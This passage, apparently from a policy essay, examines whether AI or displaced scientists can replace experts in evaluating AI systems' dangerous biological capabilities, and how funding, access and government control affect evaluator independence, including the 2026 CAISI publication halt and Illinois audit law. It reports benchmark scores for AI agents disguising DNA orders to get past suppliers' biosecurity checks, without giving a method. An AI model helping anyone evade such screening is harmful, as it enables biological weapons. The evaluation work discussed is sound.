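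Displaced social scientists also can't pay study participants without a grant. A platform could hire a political scientist to write questions about politics, but the answers wouldn't show whether a chatbot had changed anyone's vote.

### What novices can do with AI

AI systems could be a longer-lasting substitute if they let non-specialists do specialists' work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* mainly addresses misuse, but its results are also relevant to this possibility. The study's 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked either with AI or with only the internet, usually on a single longer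 task.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The usual summary, that AI made them about four times as accurate, slightly overstates the gain. The published figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones. Novices gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones without AI, and about one for every 4.6 with it.

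Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. In molecular biology, experts scored higher, at about 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. Novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, though this comparison may not include those tasks. An evaluator who hired a virologist to check an answer key would presumably allow more time and let the virologist consult others.

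The results also give little support for putting a novice between the evaluator and the AI. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so this is weak evidence that novices added anything.

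The novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. Those with AI averaged only about 45% when they said they were completely certain. That was slightly better than novices without AI, who averaged about 35% when certain, but people this unreliable can't safely approve an answer key, because they need to be able to recognise a wrong answer.

### AI agents compared with biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared biologists with AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. Both groups had to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, disguise a DNA order from suppliers' safety checks, and write code for a laboratory robot.

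Between 9 and 13 biologists did each task. They had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They received $200 for a task of up to five hours, or $40 an hour if they used all the time. Mercor offers generalists more than this, so evaluators can apparently find qualified biologists without paying the highest platform rates, though better pay might have produced more effort.

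| Task | Average score of biologists | Scores of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78, with half the models refusing all or nearly all attempts |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The average for the DNA design task combines two very different groups of biologists. The published averages and percentiles imply that five of the 12 scored about 0.75 or more, roughly as high as half of the models, while the other seven scored close to zero. Some of the failures came from programming mistakes, and Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool instead of writing code. The task therefore shows that AI agents are better than many biologists at biology done through programming, but not that they are better at biology in general.

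SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models did best where good instructions already exist. People were most competitive at getting past suppliers' checks, a task with no published method. AI might therefore help evaluators more with familiar procedures than with thinking of new threats to test. But newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the gap may already be smaller.

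Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave a model from 2025 the locations of the materials, loaded the code it wrote and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This was a standard procedure with a commercial kit, but the result suggests that evaluators could eventually test some laboratory tasks without an experienced technician.

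*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the novice study with the Active Site trial, in which AI made little difference to beginners in a laboratory. It concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones, and adds that many physical barriers could disappear if trained staff or robots carried out a plan a novice made with AI.

### Automated grading

A computer program can grade an answer if specialists can say in advance what makes it correct. For ABC-Bench's robot task, a program checks whether the code runs in a simulator and uses the right materials, volumes and incubation. Liu and colleagues prefer this method to grading by people or models, which they regard as subjective.

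A program can still give a misleading score. The simulator scores underestimated how often the robot would succeed in the laboratory, probably because the model received each error message there and could correct its code.

Research plans and long conversations have no single correct form, so evaluators may use another AI model to grade them against a list of criteria. Researchers already use models for simpler reading tasks. In the novice study, models labelled features of participants' writing without knowing who had used AI, and in ABC-Bench a model searched the transcripts for refusals. Spotting a wrong reagent, unlike spotting a refusal, requires knowledge of biology.

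To check an AI grader, evaluators can have specialists mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks. The rate of agreement can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose a specialist and the AI grader each fail 10 answers out of 100, but have only four of these in common. They agree on 88 answers, yet the grader passed six of the ten answers the specialist failed.

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

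κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The observed agreement of 88% therefore gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Evaluators should also measure how well two specialists agree with each other, because an AI grader can hardly be expected to match both if they disagree.

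Models that agree well with experts on one subject may not do so on another. On DualChem, for instance, models and experts agreed only weakly about which examples were harmful.

A specialist can check a sample of an AI grader's marks in much less time than it takes to mark every answer. If the grader makes mistakes on 10% of answers, re-marking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it makes mistakes on 2%, the chance is 45%. A small sample can therefore catch a bad grader, but it may miss rare mistakes, and a single mistake could matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

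### How far AI reduces the need for specialists

There is a good case that evaluators will need fewer specialists for tests run on a computer. A model can draft questions and flag possible errors in answer keys, a program can mark the results, and a specialist can finish checks in a day that used to take weeks. Better models should also make fewer mistakes. If a field loses a tenth of its experts while AI halves the specialist time each evaluation takes, evaluators could complete more evaluations than before.

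Safety restrictions can limit how much AI models help with evaluation, though. Three of the eight models in ABC-Bench refused every request to get past suppliers' checks, and a fourth refused more than 90%. A model that won't discuss dangerous biology can't write or mark a test of it. Evaluators could use a model without these restrictions, but they would usually have to ask the developer for access to an unrestricted version of the most capable models, and that developer might be the company they are evaluating.

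Someone also has to decide which answer is right, because when a model disagrees with the answer key, either could be wrong. The in-house experts who checked Humanity's Last Exam had models to help them but still left 689 questions for other specialists. An experiment could settle some of these disputes, but it couldn't determine whether someone could use an accurate answer to cause harm.

A model may also be a poor judge of itself or of closely related models. If it has learned something false about a virus, a copy of it will probably mark the same mistake as correct. Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each passes 10% of wrong answers, only 1% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will when their mistakes are the same. Models from different companies may make many of the same mistakes because they learn from much of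 the same text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* leaves open whether groups of models can reliably check one another. According to the paper, even human experts are starting to lose the ability to judge models reliably. If so, adding a specialist won't always make a grade trustworthy. Evaluators would then have to rely more on physical measurements like those in the Active Site trial. They could also give the grader answers that experiments have already shown to be wrong and see how many it passes.

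AI might also affect how future specialists learn. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, found AI-generated writing in 29% of the American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and none before 2023. They suggest that AI is replacing some of the work through which students become experts. But they didn't measure what the students knew, and a student who uses AI to help write a chapter may still have spent five years in the laboratory.

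### What each substitute covers

The table gives a rough judgement of where either substitute could replace researchers in publicly funded laboratories.

| Expert task | Displaced scientists | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking questions | Yes, probably for several years | Most of the drafting, but specialists still have to settle disputes |
| Setting a human score for comparison | Yes, while their knowledge is current | No, because the score has to come from people |
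| Marking answers | Yes | Yes with fixed criteria, if specialists check a sample |
| Finding bad advice in transcripts | Yes | Partly, and probably more as models improve |
| Designing and trying out laboratory tasks | Yes at first, but less as their skills age | Partly, where a robot can follow a standard procedure |
| Taking part in studies of expert users | Yes, while they still resemble working scientists | No |
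| Running studies of social effects | Only if someone pays for the study | They can help with analysis, but can't replace the participants |

The sixth premise is therefore already doubtful for benchmarks in biology and chemistry, because displaced scientists can help with them now and AI can take over more of the work later. It is more convincing for laboratory trials and studies of people. Displaced scientists could help with those for the next few years, but by the early 2030s evaluators would mostly need people with recent research experience. AI could replace those people only where machines can do the laboratory work.

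## Who employs the experts, and what independence requires

For most fields, the last step of the argument looks weak, because even a smaller pool of experts would include far more people than independent evaluators need. But independent assessment can fail even when experts are plentiful. It would fail, for example, if every virologist in a country tested AI models for the companies that made them, under contracts that kept the results secret.

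### Five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on five things, and each has a simple test:

- Who pays? Would the evaluator lose money by reporting bad results?
- Who directs the work? Could the evaluator add an experiment that nobody asked for?
- Who grants access to the model? Could anyone end the study by withdrawing it?
- Who may stop publication? Does anyone else have to approve the report?
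- Where does the evaluator hope to work next? Could an honest report cost someone a job there?

The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of evaluator, though individual contracts and grants differ.

| | Developer's contractor | Non-profit | Government institute | Academic on a public grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Donors, developers or both | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
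| Who directs the work | The developer | Its own managers, within what funders will support | Government officials | The academic, within the grant's subject |
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer, before release | The developer, usually by voluntary agreement | The developer, through its terms of use, unless anyone can download the model |
| Who may stop publication | The developer | Sometimes the developer | The government | Usually nobody |
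| Likely next employer | The same developer or a rival | A developer, a government or another non-profit | Often a developer | A university, or a developer for many students |

A developer's contractor has the least independence of the four. Its work may still be careful, since developers have their own reasons to want accurate results, but outsiders see only what the developer releases. The same company can be more independent on other projects. For example, Scale AI sells data to AI developers, but it built the DualChem chemistry benchmark with a government centre that helped choose the topics.

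Non-profits vary more in how independent they are. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, and its contract kept it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote questions for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. AI companies can also attach conditions to the access they give evaluators. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, and said this was not true of its other published reports. A non-profit that takes only donations avoids contracts like Epoch AI's but can still face conditions on access.

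Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they usually need its cooperation. In May 2026 the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Any of the three could presumably withdraw, because no law requires them to take part. Even if an evaluator is independent of developers, someone else may control what it publishes.

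### The US testing centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the centre, then called CAISI. The Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, with no public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, the centre's parent institute, took over temporarily. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

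The halt to publication came between those two departures. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models internally, and worried that people could use the newest ones for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

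Objections also came from the president's own party. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In a letter that his office released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd argued that outside researchers and companies build on the centre's findings.

The centre has continued to publish some of its research, although later news stories often say it stopped altogether. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported halt. The list of the centre's work on NIST's website also includes later assessments of two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, advice on preparing for safety incidents, and a draft guide to uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

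The list has no assessment of an American model since June. It is hard to tell how much the order changed, because the earlier assessments that name a model are also of Chinese models. The list does include a joint British and American test of a model before its release, but it appears under the centre's first name, so it dates from before June 2025.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become less complete. In its AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the latest assessments omit this subject. A political scientist or a China specialist would be well suited to that work, and the letter doesn't suggest that the centre had trouble finding one.

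In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports this plan, citing the news site The Information. Cairncross was one of the officials who had ordered the halt. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, as ABC News reported. Both spoke anonymously, so the details of this arrangement are less certain than the changes of director.

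### The government's reply

The administration has explained the changes mainly as better coordination. When the halt became public, a White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. In October a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce Department official said the commerce secretary had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

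The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of science advisers. Other people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone break into a computer system could help the next attacker. The centre did publish findings on Kimi K3 during the halt, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but that model's maker was about to let anyone download it, so the public had a particular need for a warning. An American company that controls access to its model can often fix a weakness before outsiders learn of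 it. The security argument supports withholding methods and delaying some results more than it supports withholding a general conclusion about whether a model is safe to release.

The government's use of its discretion is also hard to check. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project in September, but then declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

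The centre was never independent of the president, who appoints the head of the department it belongs to. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official duties include being the industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Those duties give the centre some reason to avoid embarrassing American companies even when nobody tells it to. The move to the White House changed which officials direct the centre, and the June order affected what the public could read.

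### Experts without an audience

None of these events followed from a shortage of experts. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. The centre was still testing models in the summer of 2026. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the Commerce Department forced the model off the market in June, though the test results seem to have had little influence on that decision. Funding another hundred virologists would not have changed who made the decision or who could publish the results.

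The centre's influence is a separate problem from its independence. Neither the rest of the government nor the developers have to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it has more influence across government. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. However, the developers published these reports themselves, so they had some choice about what to include.

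A loss of independence can eventually cause a shortage of experts. Academics often accept low pay for evaluation work because they can publish it. An institute that can't promise publication will probably find it harder to recruit a virologist on leave from a university than one who already works for a company. The 2026 case therefore weakens the claim that budget cuts are the main threat to independent assessment, but it also suggests that governments need other places where experts can work.

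### What publicly funded academics add

An academic with a public grant can study questions that neither developers nor ministers want answered. If developers stop reporting on bias, a sociologist can keep measuring it. Academics can also publish negative results without losing customers.

A medical example shows how useful an independent evaluation can be. Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its predictions with the records of about 27,700 patients at their hospital. They measured how often the program gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%, Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the researchers found 63%. At the usual setting for alerts, the program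 missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic replied that hospitals need to adjust the program before they use it.

The researchers needed doctors to decide which patients had actually had sepsis, but they didn't need special access from Epic because their hospital already had the software. Much useful work on chatbots can likewise be done without special access from the developer once a product is on sale.

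Academics can check evaluators as well as developers. In March 2026, Princeton researchers used their own work on the reliability of AI agents to comment on the testing centre's draft advice about benchmarks (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). A contractor hoping to win work from the centre might be more cautious about criticising it.

A public grant gives less protection from the government than from companies. A political scientist who lost a misinformation grant in 2025 was not, in practice, free to choose what to study. Researchers are safer when they can also apply to foundations, their own universities or another country's funding agency.

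### Access, clearance and speed

Critics of relying on academics reply that academics can't do the most urgent tests, which is mostly true for models that haven't been released. University researchers usually see a model only after its release, with filters that block dangerous requests, and the developer can close their accounts if they break its terms of use. They can avoid these limits by downloading one of the many strong models that are open to anyone, but the most capable models can't be downloaded.

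In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would make permanent a programme that gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worries that advanced AI research could otherwise happen only inside large companies. Extra computing power would let a university run a large open model, but it wouldn't give the university access to a closed one unless the company agreed to share it.

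Few academics have security clearances, so most could not take part in the classified testing that the June order set up. Even with a clearance, a virologist who took part might not be free to report the results, because people with access to classified information often have to submit related writing to the government before they publish it.

Academic work is also slow. The executive order asks developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, while NSF usually takes about six months to decide on a proposal. A researcher who applied for a grant on the first day of a 30-day window would hear back about five months after the model was released. That delay matters a great deal for a dangerous-capability evaluation meant to inform the release, but less for a study of loneliness or employment, which has to wait until people have used the product for some time.

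The three objections are therefore a good reason for governments and non-profits to evaluate AI systems before release. After release, academics can check claims that developers made at launch and study effects that nobody could have measured earlier.

A loss of public grants can weaken independent evaluation without reducing the number of experts. Suppose 200 of a country's 2,000 virologists lose their grants and start earning part of their income from AI developers. The country still has 2,000 virologists, but an independent evaluator can now choose only from the 1,800 who have no conflict of interest.

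### Yearly audits in Illinois

The demand for outside evaluators is about to grow. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Two earlier state laws have no such requirement. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

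The Illinois law protects some aspects of auditor independence better than others. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, which is stronger than access by voluntary agreement. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit clause also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer.

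Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's signed report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality.

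The Illinois law may create less demand for virologists than its subject suggests. The risks it covers include expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, but the audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by following a framework that requires very little. Auditors need experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of advanced AI models, but the clause doesn't require anyone who understands viruses or chemicals. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, calls for expertise in the risk itself.

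The law could still create work for biologists indirectly. A framework has to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promises a yearly test by independent virologists, an auditor can check whether the test took place.

Industry groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audits as premature, because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that people who work on AI safety have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

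Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules, while AI evaluators know the models. They add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, and that the law forbids these relationships. The law's wording is narrower. It bars a financial interest and expressly allows payment for services, so a shared research project without any investment might be acceptable. Both writers helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain if Illinois needed a new profession.

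### Changing who pays

Different remedies address different parts of the problem, and a pooled fee would address payment. Every large developer would pay into a fund, and someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and published it in 2013. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the real figure was 59%.

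For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, central payment may not explain the whole improvement. A similar scheme for AI audits might also work less well, because repeating a smoke measurement is easier than checking someone's judgement about the risk from an AI model.

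The cost looks manageable. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the federal testing centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. If ten developers split this equally, each would pay $8.4 million, which is less than 1.7% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold. Smaller developers would pay less if the fee were proportional to revenue.

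Independence depends largely on who controls the fund. Сизов (2026) reports in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it through fees. An industry body could recruit quickly and pay well, but if developers also chose its managers, they could regain the influence they had given up over individual contracts.

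A draft bill in Congress would instead have the federal centre license private organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing could stop a developer from using an unqualified friend as its auditor. It would also give more responsibility to a centre whose own independence is in doubt.

### Protecting access and publication

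Researchers could get protected access in two ways. Developers could promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing in good faith, as more than 100 researchers requested in a 2024 open letter. Or a law could require companies to cooperate. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers approved by a national regulator. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The rule was written for social media and search engines, so applying it to unreleased AI models would take new legislation and strict security.

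Protected access would address the weakest part of academic independence and give the public another source of information if a government institute stopped reporting. It would do little for a laboratory that had lost its staff, so it works best alongside stable grants.

Governments could also protect the institutes. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to establish the American centre in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. But a law that only establishes the centre would not stop officials from withholding its reports. To prevent that, Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every assessment by a fixed date, with a written reason for anything it left out. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, though courts might not let it limit a president's power to dismiss officials.

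### Finding experts in time

Standing panels of experts mainly save time, because members would have done the paperwork before an evaluator with 30 days to work needed them. A panel would also help an institute without its own virologist. It adds little independence if officials can dismiss members who disagree with them. Fixed terms and the right to publish a dissenting opinion would make it more independent.

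Evaluation fellowships in departments outside AI would most directly address the original worry about research budgets. They would pay doctoral students in virology, chemistry, psychology or political science to spend part of their training on AI evaluation. Fifty fellowships at about $53,000 each, the stipend and tuition allowance of an NSF graduate fellowship, would cost roughly $2.7 million a year, not much more than the Active Site trial cost. The benefit would come slowly, and each student would still need a laboratory with a grant.

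Fellowships could also affect where evaluators hope to work next. A young virologist who can return to a university post has less reason to please a developer, but one whose only job offer comes from a developer may take her training there. IFP proposes that Congress create a foundation to help NIST fund the training of specialists. The foundation could accept private donations, so it would need a rule about money from AI companies. Otherwise, a developer could pay to train the people who later evaluate its models.
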